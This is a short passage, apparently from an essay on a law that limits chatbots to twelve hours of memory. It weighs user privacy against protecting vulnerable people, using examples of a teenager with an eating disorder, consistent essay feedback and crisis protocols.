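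The law's twelve-hour limit can bring privacy and protection into conflict. If a teenager tells a chatbot about her eating disorder on Monday and asks for a diet plan on Wednesday, the chatbot is not allowed to use what she told it, even to refuse the request. The law separately bans content that promotes disordered eating, but an ordinary diet plan might look harmless without that information.

Some protection doesn't require knowing who is vulnerable. A chatbot can give everyone the same verdict on the same essay without inferring the writer's self-esteem, and developers can test for this consistency with invented profiles instead of real people's data. Crisis protocols can respond to what a user has just written without storing it. Inferring vulnerability is hardest to avoid when the right response depends on a person's history, such as when someone has been asking the same chatbot for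 months whether he is worthless.
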